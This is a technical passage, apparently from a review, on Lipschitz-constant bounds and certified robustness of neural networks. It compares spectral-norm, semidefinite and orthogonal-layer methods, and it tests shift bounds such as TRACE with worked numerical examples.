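Usually nobody knows the range of the ratios, but a lower bound on one network's Lipschitz constant and an upper bound on another's can sometimes show which constant is larger. If the steepest slope found in network A exceeds the product for network B, then A has the larger constant. Most pairs of ordinary networks would fail this test because their lower and upper bounds are so far apart. Even when a pair passes, the test doesn't show which network has the larger robust error.

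To make a prediction, an experimenter can estimate the correction factor k from the margins and errors of some networks and apply it to others. If k ranges from 40 to 60 and the experimenter uses 50, the predicted radius for a given error will be wrong by at most 25%, which is good enough for many purposes. But dividing the bound by 50 would make it invalid as a proof.

### An early comparison of bounds

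In 2018, the spectral-norm product was already known to give weak guarantees. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, compared it with two alternatives on MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 500 units. They limited shifts in ℓ∞, so their spectral bound has an additional factor of √784 = 28 to convert the radius to ℓ2. Write W for the first layer's weights and v for the difference between the output weights of two classes. The spectral bound on the change in the difference between those two logits is

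28 · ε · ‖W‖₂ · ‖v‖₂.

A second bound replaces ‖W‖₂ with the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller. The paper's own bound directly uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the right norm for ℓ∞ shifts. Within the allowed region, the difference between two logits can change by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient. The gradient depends on the input only through the slopes of the hidden units, which lie between 0 and 1, so the bound takes the maximum over every combination of slopes, including combinations that no input can produce.

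That maximisation is still intractable in general, and it resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph in two. It is therefore relaxed to a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. The program depends only on the weights, so one solution per pair of classes covers the whole test set. Each solution took about ten minutes, and all the pairs for a ten-class network took around eight hours.

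The semidefinite bound can be much tighter than the spectral bound. Suppose the first layer multiplies two inputs by 10 and 1, and the output weights are 1 and 10. When both units are on, the gradient is (10, 10), so its ℓ1 norm is 20. The semidefinite bound is also 20. The spectral bound is √2 × 10 × 10.05 ≈ 142, because it multiplies the largest stretches of the two layers together and then applies a factor of √2 to convert between norms.

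Raghunathan and colleagues compared all three bounds on the error with the error under PGD over a range of radii. They tested five networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one with a penalty on spectral norms, one with a penalty on Frobenius norms, and one trained to minimise the semidefinite bound. The semidefinite bound was the tightest for every network, but for most of them it was still too high to be useful. The adversarially trained network had an error of 11% under PGD at ε = 0.1, but the guaranteed upper bound on its error was far higher.

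They also exchanged networks with Kolter and Wong, who had independently developed a bound based on linear programming. Each group had trained a network with the same architecture to suit its own bound. The results at ε = 0.1 were as follows.

| Network trained to minimise | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound on error | Linear-programming bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
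| Linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Both networks were fairly robust, but each bound guaranteed almost nothing about the network trained for the other bound. A bound this loose can therefore result from a mismatch with the network, so it is weak evidence that the network is fragile. For the same reason, a bound that works well on networks trained for it may guarantee little about an ordinary network.

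### Training against the bound

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds the certificate into the loss. During training, it adds √2·L·ε to the logit of every incorrect class, using an upper bound for L. If the logits are 6, 2 and 1, the first class is correct, L is 10 and ε is 0.1, the method raises the incorrect logits to 3.41 and 2.41, and the log-loss rises from 0.025 to 0.098. The network can reduce this loss by widening its margins or by lowering the bound on L. Enlarging all the logits helps only on images that the bound already certifies, because the added term grows with the logits.

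GloRo networks, from Leino and colleagues (2021), add a class for "not certified". Its logit is the highest score that any wrong class could reach relative to the predicted one within ε, according to the Lipschitz bound. In the same example, this logit would be 3.41 if the bound on every difference were √2·L. Training pushes the correct class's logit above those of the wrong classes and the added class. At test time, the network certifies a prediction only if its logit exceeds that of the added class. The guarantee depends on the computed bound being correct, which is why the error that Tobler and colleagues found in Leino's program was damaging.

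Neither method requires the product to be tight at the start of training. If it is loose, the handicap is large, which pushes training toward weights that make the product smaller.

### Penalising the product until it is tight

Kuang and colleagues tighten the estimate by adding 0.01 times the product of the layers' spectral norms to the log-loss during training. To measure the looseness that remains, they search for the steepest slope between two inputs, starting from pairs of training images and keeping the steepest result of twenty optimisation runs. This gives a better lower bound on the Lipschitz constant than a slope between unmodified images, because the search can move both points.

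| MNIST network | Product | Steepest slope found | Looseness ratio at most | Clean error | Error under PGD at ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 187.32 | 58.99 | 3.18 | 1.70% | 13.04% |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 | 1.41% | 4.90% |

The product for the penalised network is at most 10% above its true constant. The same can't be said of Bose's networks, where the lower and upper bounds on the constant differ by a factor of 36 or more. The penalty also lowered L by a factor of at least 58.99/5.69, or about 10. The steepest slope in the unpenalised network (58.99) exceeds the product for the penalised one (5.69), so this pair passes the demanding test for a ranking.

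The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. The penalty depends only on the largest singular value in each layer, so training can increase the others without raising the penalty. In the penalised networks, most singular values in a layer ended up close to the largest. If a layer stretches every direction about equally, it no longer matters whether the direction it stretches most lines up with the next layer's.

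Without activations, the earlier pair of layers with opposed stretches multiplied its input by only 10, although its product was 100. Two layers that each multiply everything by √10 compute the same function with a product of 10. A penalty on the product favours this second version, for which the estimate is exact.

Activations can still make the estimate loose, because a ReLU that is off removes its coordinate. Kuang and colleagues tried two activations that never switch off. One returns both the cosine and the sine of each input, and its derivative has length 1 everywhere because cos² + sin² = 1. The other is the absolute value, whose slope is 1 or −1. In their comparisons, the absolute value often gave the tightest bounds and best fit, while ReLU often gave the loosest bounds and worst fit. For deeper networks, though, they attribute most of the improvement to the penalty and much less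 to the activation.

The penalised network's global bound of 5.69 compares well even with local bounds on an MNIST classifier of similar accuracy that Xu and Sivaranjani trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. According to Kuang and colleagues, the global bound is similar to the local bounds at a radius of 1/256 and about a tenth of those at a radius of 0.5. The two networks' errors under attack differed by at most about one percentage point at each radius tested.

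Raghunathan and colleagues had found that penalising spectral norms did not help. At the radii they tested, their spectrally penalised network had a higher error under an actual attack than the maximum error guaranteed for the network they trained on a semidefinite bound. Differences in method could explain the disagreement, since they penalised the sum of the norms, used a hinge loss, and measured ℓ∞ shifts, against which a small spectral norm protects much less than it does against ℓ2 shifts.

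The tight product also makes the linear claim easier to judge, because a loose estimate can no longer explain a failure. The penalty reduced the excess error at 0.5 from 11.3 to 3.5 percentage points, a factor of 3.2, while L fell by a factor of between 10 and 36. Excess error is therefore not proportional to L for this pair, even allowing for all the uncertainty in L. The scale-free version, in which the error depends on L divided by the margins, might still hold if the penalty also shrank the margins. If the error grows roughly linearly with that ratio, the margins would have to be 3 to 11 times smaller.

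Kuang and colleagues also trained MNIST networks to meet ten target bounds between 10 and 100. For most targets, penalising the product and using cosine and sine activations gave a lower training log-loss than several specialised methods, including Wang and Manchester's layers. These networks output nine scores and convert them to ten logits that sum to zero, so they waste none of the allowed Lipschitz constant on a term shared by every logit. The log-loss results show that a network can fit its training data well under a product constraint, but they do not measure how well it resists attacks.

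### Fixing the constant in advance

One can build each layer so that its Lipschitz constant is known, instead of penalising the product of the constants. Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm makes its largest singular value 1, but the others may be much smaller, so the bound on the whole network can still be loose. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector because all its singular values are 1. Networks of such layers often use activations that also preserve length, such as MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs. A final scaling lets the designer choose the bound on the whole network.

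Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with enforced bounds between 1 and 128. They report accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least 36/255. The table adds the share of correctly classified images that the attack flips, calculated from their three-run averages.

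| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 0.5 | Correct images flipped | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 25% | 55.9% |
| Bound of 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 34% | 62.1% |
| Bound of 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 46% | 47.2% |
| Bound of 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 52% | 30.8% |
| Bound of 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 63% | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 43.3% | 50% | 34.5% |
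| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.9% | 53.0% | 31% | 63.1% |
| PGD adversarial training, no bound | 87.0% | 61.9% | 29% | None computed |
| Ordinary, no bound | 93.0% | 0.3% | Nearly 100% | None computed |

The certified and attacked columns use different radii, so the difference between them does not measure how loose the certificate is. Certified accuracy can also exceed attacked accuracy without contradiction, because the attack radius is 3.5 times larger.

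Among the five networks with fixed bounds, and so within one architecture and one training method, the enforced bound perfectly ranks the damage done by the attack. As the bound rises from 1 to 128, the share of correctly classified images that the attack flips rises from 25% to 63%. But a linear prediction would be far too high, because this 128-fold increase in the bound raises the damage only 2.5-fold. The ranking is also little help in choosing a network. The network with a bound of 4 has the highest accuracy under attack, because tightening the bound to 1 lowers clean accuracy by more than it reduces the loss under attack.

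For the network with a bound of 128, certification at 36/255 requires a margin of 25.6, and only 0.8% of the test images are correctly classified with a margin that large. Yet 32.8% are still correctly classified under AutoAttack at 0.5. If AutoAttack missed few mistakes, about 32% of the test images start with a margin below 25.6 and keep a positive margin over a distance of 0.5, so their margins fall by less than 51 per unit of distance. The bound allows a fall of 181 per unit, which overstates the worst fall for those images by a factor of at least 3.5.

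LiST sets the bound automatically using calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A calibrated network is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. After each pass through the training data, the method finds the temperature T, the divisor of the logits that minimizes log-loss on held-out images. A T above 1 means the network is overconfident. The method then divides the enforced bound by T and continues training.

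On CIFAR-10, the bound settled at about 34.7. Starting values between 0.01 and 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. The network with a fixed bound of 1 was badly underconfident, with average confidence 23 percentage points below its accuracy.

Calibration is a reasonable way to choose L if the probabilities matter, but the L it gives doesn't produce the best certificate. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge this and use an offset, which lowers the correct logit during training so that the network has to produce larger margins. An offset of 3 raised certified accuracy from 34.5% to 63.1% but lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points. The 34.5% figure is also less stable than it looks, because their separate ablation gives only 25.8% for LiST on the full CIFAR-10 training set with similar clean accuracy.

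The guarantees are weaker on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, LiST had a clean accuracy of 57.3%, an accuracy of 21.3% under attacks of size 0.5, and a certified accuracy of 10.4% at radius 36/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 42.8%, 21.5% and 12.9%. On both datasets, LiST classified more images correctly under the larger attack than the bound could certify at the smaller radius.

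Adversarial training still gave the best measured robustness on CIFAR-10 by a wide margin. Its accuracy of 61.9% at a radius of 0.5 nearly matches the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, which applies only at a radius of 0.14. A designer who needs a proof may accept lower measured robustness, but one who only needs a robust network has little reason to choose the smallest Lipschitz constant.

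### Does a small constant limit what a network can fit?

In 2018, Huster and colleagues argued that limiting the product of layer norms excludes some simple functions with small Lipschitz constants. Their example was the absolute value, |x|, which has L = 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of that network's two layer norms is 2.

No other choice of weights in a network with one hidden layer gives a smaller product of the two layers' norms. The units with positive input weights must eventually give a slope of 1 to the right of zero, and those with negative input weights must eventually give a slope of −1 to the left. If we multiply each unit's input weight by its output weight, the absolute values of the results must therefore add up to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the layers' norms is then at least 2. If training requires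 that product to be at most 1, the network cannot represent |x|, even though |x| satisfies the intended limit on L.

Béthune and colleagues replied in 2022 that this need not reduce a classifier's accuracy, because rescaling the scores does not move the decision boundary. For example, |x|/2 − 1/2 has the same sign as |x| − 1 everywhere, and a ReLU network can compute it with a product of 1. They also argued that the settings of the loss control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

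The results from Chiron and colleagues support this reply. Their network trained with a Lipschitz bound of 1 was only 63.1% accurate, but dividing the logits of their network with a bound of 128 by 128 gives a network that also has a bound of 1 and is 88.6% accurate. Both networks belong to the same class of functions, so the difference comes from training. Log-loss treats small logits as low confidence, so training with a bound of 1 favors using the network's limited slope for wide margins.

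The objection still applies to certificates. The point x = 3 is 2 units from the boundary |x| = 1, but the rescaled ReLU score there is 1 and the product is 1, so the certified radius is only 1. Rescaling does not change the ratio of score to product. Changing to an absolute-value activation does, because the network can then compute |x| − 1 directly with a product of 1, which gives the full radius of 2.

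### The bound needed by a transformer

Newhouse and colleagues tried to keep the Lipschitz bound small in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Standard attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so they modified the attention, rescaled the skip connections and removed the normalisation layers. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text.

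At 145 million parameters, on internet text, the drop in accuracy was much larger. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21.2% of the validation tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

That bound is too loose to give any practical guarantee. With a margin of 10, it would certify a radius of around 10⁻²⁶³, far smaller than the smallest positive number a standard 32-bit float can store. Text also changes by whole tokens, so a guarantee for such tiny shifts doesn't cover any actual edit.

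With a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, the transformer's margins are tiny compared with how fast the bound allows them to fall. This does not mean that an accurate transformer must have a huge Lipschitz constant, because dividing the final logits by 10²⁶⁴ would, in exact arithmetic, reduce the bound to 1 without changing the accuracy.

The bound may also be far above the true constant. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the constrained model operates far from the worst case, but a model with small activations can still have a steep slope over a very short distance.

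## Testing the bound on shifts between real distributions

In the attacks described so far, an adversary chose each shift to raise the risk as much as possible. A change of camera, hospital or year also shifts a network's inputs, but nobody chooses its direction, so the risk may rise by much less than the bound allows, or even fall.

To test the bound on such a shift, the experimenter needs labelled samples from the original and shifted distributions. They estimate ρ as the W1 distance between the two sets of inputs, multiply it by λ and an estimate of L, and compare the result with the measured change in average loss. If ρ = 0.5, L = 20 and λ = √2, the bound on the rise in loss is 14.1. A measured rise from 0.3 to 0.7 would be about 3% of that.

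One such comparison only checks whether the bound holds. The radius test needs a series of shifts of increasing size, such as photographs taken one, two and four years after training. For the network test, the experimenter can run many networks on the same shift. The networks then share one pixel-space ρ, so an error in ρ changes the slope of the plot but not whether the points lie on a line.

### Labels have to move with the inputs

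The bound limits how much the loss changes when an input moves and its label stays the same. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the labels change too. The original inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every label is 0, and the predictor always outputs 0, so its error is zero. The shifted inputs have moved by at most ρ, but every label is now 1, so the error is 100%, however small ρ is. Because the predictor is constant, its Lipschitz constant L is 0 and the bound allows no increase in loss.

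The bound can fail even under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. Gokavarapu and colleagues make this assumption, which is the usual safeguard. Suppose the correct label is 0 below x = 0.5 and 1 above it, both before and after the shift. If all the inputs move from 0.49 to 0.51, the constant predictor again goes from zero error to 100%, with ρ = 0.02 and L = 0. The proof is wrong here because it averages the loss over the same label probabilities at both points, although their correct labels differ.

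The bound holds if each shifted input keeps the label of the input it came from, as when two cameras photograph the same scenes. With two unrelated samples, the experimenter can restrict matches to inputs of the same class, provided the classes are equally common in both samples. The resulting ρ is at least as large as the ordinary W1 distance, and computing ρ requires labels for both samples.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, instead add a term for the labels. They match the inputs of the two distributions by optimal transport, with a small entropy penalty that makes the matching unique, and average the distance between the label distributions of matched inputs. If κ is that average and λ_y is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the label, then

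shifted risk ≤ original risk + λ·L·ρ + λ_y·κ.

In the example with inputs at 0.49 and 0.51, κ = 1, which covers the whole increase in error. Chen and Xia call κ a measure of concept shift, but it can be large, as here, even if the labelling rule is unchanged.

### Estimating ρ

Two samples from the same distribution are some distance apart because their points don't coincide, so the W1 distance between samples tends to overestimate the distance between the distributions. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a sample of n points in d dimensions converges to its distribution at a rate of n^(−1/d) when d is above 2. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as many points, or 1,024 times as many in 10 dimensions and about 10²¹ times as many in 70. Convergence may be faster for images, since they vary in far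 fewer ways than they have pixels.

Chen and Xia showed the effect with pairs of samples from one normal distribution, for which the true distance is zero. The estimate rose steeply with dimension, and much larger samples barely lowered it. Their correction splits each sample in half and computes four distances: two between halves of different samples, and one between the two halves of each sample. It subtracts the mean squared distance within samples from the mean squared distance between samples, then takes the square root of the result's absolute value. If the distances between samples are both 10 and those within samples are both 8, the corrected estimate is √(100 − 64) = 6. In 70 dimensions, with one distribution moved by a known amount, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance.

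They also prove that the corrected estimate converges, but only above a minimum sample size. That minimum grows faster than (1/error)^(d+2), so it still increases at least exponentially with the dimension d. The corrected estimate can also fall below the true ρ, in which case multiplying it by L doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

Even an exact ρ can be misleading if it is measured in pixels. Moving a fine checkerboard sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. On a 28-by-28 image, this is an ℓ2 distance of 28, the largest possible. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, which most people would hardly notice, moves the image by 5.54. The steepest slope Bose found between test images was 19.28, so for that network, the bound with any valid global L would allow the log-loss to rise by at least √2 × 19.28 × 5.54 = 151.

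Researchers often measure distance between features instead, meaning the outputs of a late layer of a trained network. Harmless changes, such as a change in brightness, may then add little to the distance, and features have fewer dimensions than pixels. But converting a feature distance back into a pixel distance requires that the features never shrink distances by more than a known factor. Features that ignore brightness violate this condition because they map images with very different pixels to nearly the same point.

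Chen and Xia avoid the conversion by treating the network's features as the input and using only the Lipschitz constant of the final layer. For a linear classifier followed by softmax, they prove that this constant is half the largest distance between two rows of the weight matrix, with changes in the probabilities measured in ℓ1. But ρ then depends on the network. If the earlier layers magnify a change of camera, ρ increases while L stays the same, so the comparison no longer tests the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

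### TRACE

Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply the bound to replacing a model. A hospital might retrain a model on images from a new scanner and want to know how its risk on the old scanner's patients will change. TRACE bounds the size of that change by adding up four gaps:

- the old model's risk on the original distribution, against its average loss on the original training sample;
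- that average loss, against the new model's average loss on the shifted training sample;
- the new model's average loss on the shifted sample, against its risk on the whole shifted distribution;
- the new model's risk on the shifted distribution, against its risk on the original one.

The last of these is the quantity that L·ρ is meant to bound. The difference between the two average losses also has two parts. Changing the sample while keeping the old model adds at most another L·ρ (plus an allowance for random labels), and changing the model while keeping the sample adds at most √2 times the average distance between the two models' logits. The full estimate therefore contains ρ times the sum of both models' Lipschitz constants, plus terms for sampling error. The proof relies on covariate shift and has the same gap as the proof by Gokavarapu and colleagues.

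In place of L, Anjidani and colleagues use the 99th percentile of the loss gradient's norm on held-out examples. This gives no guarantee, because their theorem holds only if the percentile is at least the true constant. Since no gradient norm can exceed that constant, about 1% of the examples would have to reach it exactly for the theorem to hold. A statistical inequality limits the error in estimating the percentile, but the true constant can be any distance above the percentile. In the earlier example with slope 100 on a thousandth of the inputs and 0.1 elsewhere, the 99th percentile is 0.1. Moving every input by 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.0200, twice the predicted 0.01.

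They estimate ρ with a Sinkhorn divergence, a fast approximation to optimal transport that subtracts a correction for each sample's distance to itself. In the image experiments, they compute it between features from a fixed ResNet-50. Their cost function is the squared Euclidean distance, whereas W1 uses the unsquared distance. If every feature vector moves by 0.1, W1 is 0.1 but the squared cost is 0.01. Without a square root at the end, doubling the shift quadruples the estimate of ρ.

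Anjidani and colleagues say that TRACE captures the true rate at which the risk difference grows in a linear regression example. They conclude that this growth is linear in the shift, but their formulas make it quadratic. They derive that the difference in weights between the old model and one trained on shifted inputs grows with the square of the shift, but later treat it as linear. With one input, a true weight of 1 and a regularisation strength of 1, the old model's weight is 0.5. Training on inputs whose mean has moved by 0.1 gives a weight of 0.5025, and a move of 0.2 gives 0.5098. The risks on the original distribution differ by 0.0025 and 0.0097, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the difference. The old model's risk on the shifted inputs also rises quadratically, by 0.0025 and 0.01.

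They next tested TRACE on two synthetic datasets. They rotated and moved two clusters of points ("blobs") and twisted two interlocking crescents ("moons"). The table gives their results for samples of 2,000.

| Data and shift size | Measured change in risk | TRACE estimate | Part from L·ρ | Part from model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs, 0.25 | 0.047 | 2.09 | 0.0003 | 2.06 |
| Blobs, 1.0 | 0.710 | 32.7 | 0.005 | 32.7 |
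| Moons, 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Moons, 1.0 | 0.049 | 6.41 | 3.36 | 3.03 |
| Moons, 2.0 | 0.330 | 21.5 | 9.50 | 12.0 |

The estimates are 45 to 131 times the measured changes, but they rank the shifts well. Across all the settings, the rank correlation between a simplified score and the measured change was 0.98 for the blobs and 0.82 for the moons. Almost all of the blobs estimate comes from the difference between the models, so the blobs correlation is not evidence about L·ρ. For the moons, the L·ρ part of the estimate rose about 11-fold between shifts of 0.25 and 1.0, while the measured change rose about fourfold.

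The image experiments used DomainNet, a collection of object images in different styles. Anjidani and colleagues started with a classifier trained on photographs, added 50 labelled paintings in each of five rounds, and measured how much the error on photographs changed. When they chose paintings to minimise the Sinkhorn distance, the distance fell fivefold, from 0.0182 to 0.0034. The change in error rose from 5.8 percentage points to 8.7 in the second round and ended at 5.1, only 12% below where it started. The L·ρ part made up about 1% or less of the score.

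They report that the ratio of the estimate to the measured change stayed between 5 and 9. That range holds only for this way of choosing paintings, and with a different distance measure the ratio ran from 11.9 to 29.8. The size of the ratios also depends on the units, because they match the simplified score, in units of loss, divided by a change in percentage points. Writing 5.82 points as 0.0582 would change the first ratio from 7.34 to 734.

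TRACE's best result came from ranking 20 models fine-tuned on sketches. The rank correlation between the score and the measured change in risk on photographs was 0.944, and at one threshold the score perfectly separated harmful updates from harmless ones. But ρ was nearly the same for all 20 models, and Anjidani and colleagues acknowledge that the score was effectively the distance between the old and new models' outputs. The score is a promising way to screen updates, but this result does not test whether risk follows L·ρ.

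### A certificate in one dimension, and tests with a label term

Gokavarapu and colleagues state the ρ·L bound for networks, with L supplied by a verifier, but their shift example uses only a linear model with one input, f(x) = w·x + b, and the hinge loss. In one dimension, W1 between two samples of equal size is the average distance between corresponding points after both samples are sorted. If the original inputs are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and the shifted ones are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the distances are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so ρ = 0.1. With w = 3, the average loss can rise by at most 0.3 if each shifted point keeps the label of its match. The example avoids the difficulty of estimating ρ and L for a network on images.

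In one test of their bound on real data, Chen and Xia predicted the transition temperatures of mutated enzymes from 20 features. They trained a three-layer network on 60 enzyme families and tested it on 120 others, using semidefinite programming to bound L. Most of the estimated bounds were only slightly larger than the test errors, which is unusually tight. But Chen and Xia attribute the network's failure on new families to large changes in the labels, so the result is better evidence for the label term than for L·ρ.

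Their image tests computed the bound from the network's features and the final layer's Lipschitz constant. On ColoredMNIST, a set of digits whose colours change between domains, the bound tracked the test error well across training checkpoints. Methods that pull the features of different domains together gave lower bounds and lower errors. On PACS, which has objects in several artistic styles, the bound was much looser but followed the same trend as the error within each run. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the bound includes the error on the original data, which usually falls during training along with the test error.

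A synthetic test isolates the input shift better. Chen and Xia trained a logistic regression on ten features and moved the test inputs in a random direction. The true rule has a weight vector of length 1, so a model that learns it has L = 0.25, and a shift of 2 adds 0.5 to the bound. The measured error hardly changed, because the model had learned the rule almost exactly and its predictions were also accurate on the shifted inputs.

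Li and colleagues report an example in which linear dependence on the size of the shift, ρ, cannot be improved for standard training. A linear bound is therefore the best general bound in ρ alone, but an example built to reach that bound is weak evidence about ordinary shifts.

### Random noise and ordinary corruptions

Noise usually does far less damage than an attack of the same length because it seldom points in the worst direction. Near an input, a shift δ changes the margin by about g·δ, where g is the margin's gradient. The worst shift of length ε lies along the gradient and changes the margin by ‖g‖·ε. A random shift of the same length in d dimensions typically changes it by ‖g‖·ε/√d. CIFAR-10 inputs have 3,072 dimensions, so noise typically changes the margin by about 1/55 as much as the worst shift.

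Noise is also as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, so the first-order effects cancel in the average loss, leaving only the effects of curvature. The table reuses the two-class example, in which the margin is 3 and the worst shift lowers it by 10 per unit of distance, but now with 3,072 inputs and logits that are linear in the input.

| Shift | ℓ2 length | Typical change in margin | Rise in average log-loss | Lipschitz bound |
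|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst direction | 0.3 | −3 | 0.645 | 3 |
| Random noise | 0.3 | ±0.054 | 0.00007 | 3 |
| Worst direction | 5.54 | −55 | 52.4 | 55.4 |
| Random noise, 0.1 per pixel | 5.54 | ±1 | 0.027 | 55.4 |

For noise of 0.1 per pixel, the bound is about 2,000 times too high, even though L is exact. It is within 6% of the rise for an attack of the same length. Replacing the spectral-norm product with a better estimate of L would therefore not fix the prediction for noise.

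Measurements on deeper networks are consistent with this. In a simulation by Soleymani and colleagues, a constructed pair of batches showed exponential growth, but random pairs did not. They also tested two kinds of noise on a trained ResNet-56. Both were equally strong, so they had the same L·ε, but one lowered accuracy much more than the other. Direction therefore matters even among random shifts, and no formula based on L·ε alone could predict both results. Neither experiment compared noise with an attack of the same length on a trained classifier, which would measure the gap directly.

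Blur, fog and brightness changes shift images in systematic directions, unlike random noise. Brightening moves every image the same way, so its effects need not cancel across the data. If the margin's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with that direction, the margin changes by a tenth of the worst case, which is over five times the typical effect of noise on CIFAR-10. If the gradient's entries sum to zero, brightening has no first-order effect. A corruption can also remove exactly the information a network relies on, as when a classifier that identifies objects by colour receives images from a greyscale camera. The damage may then be much closer to the worst case.
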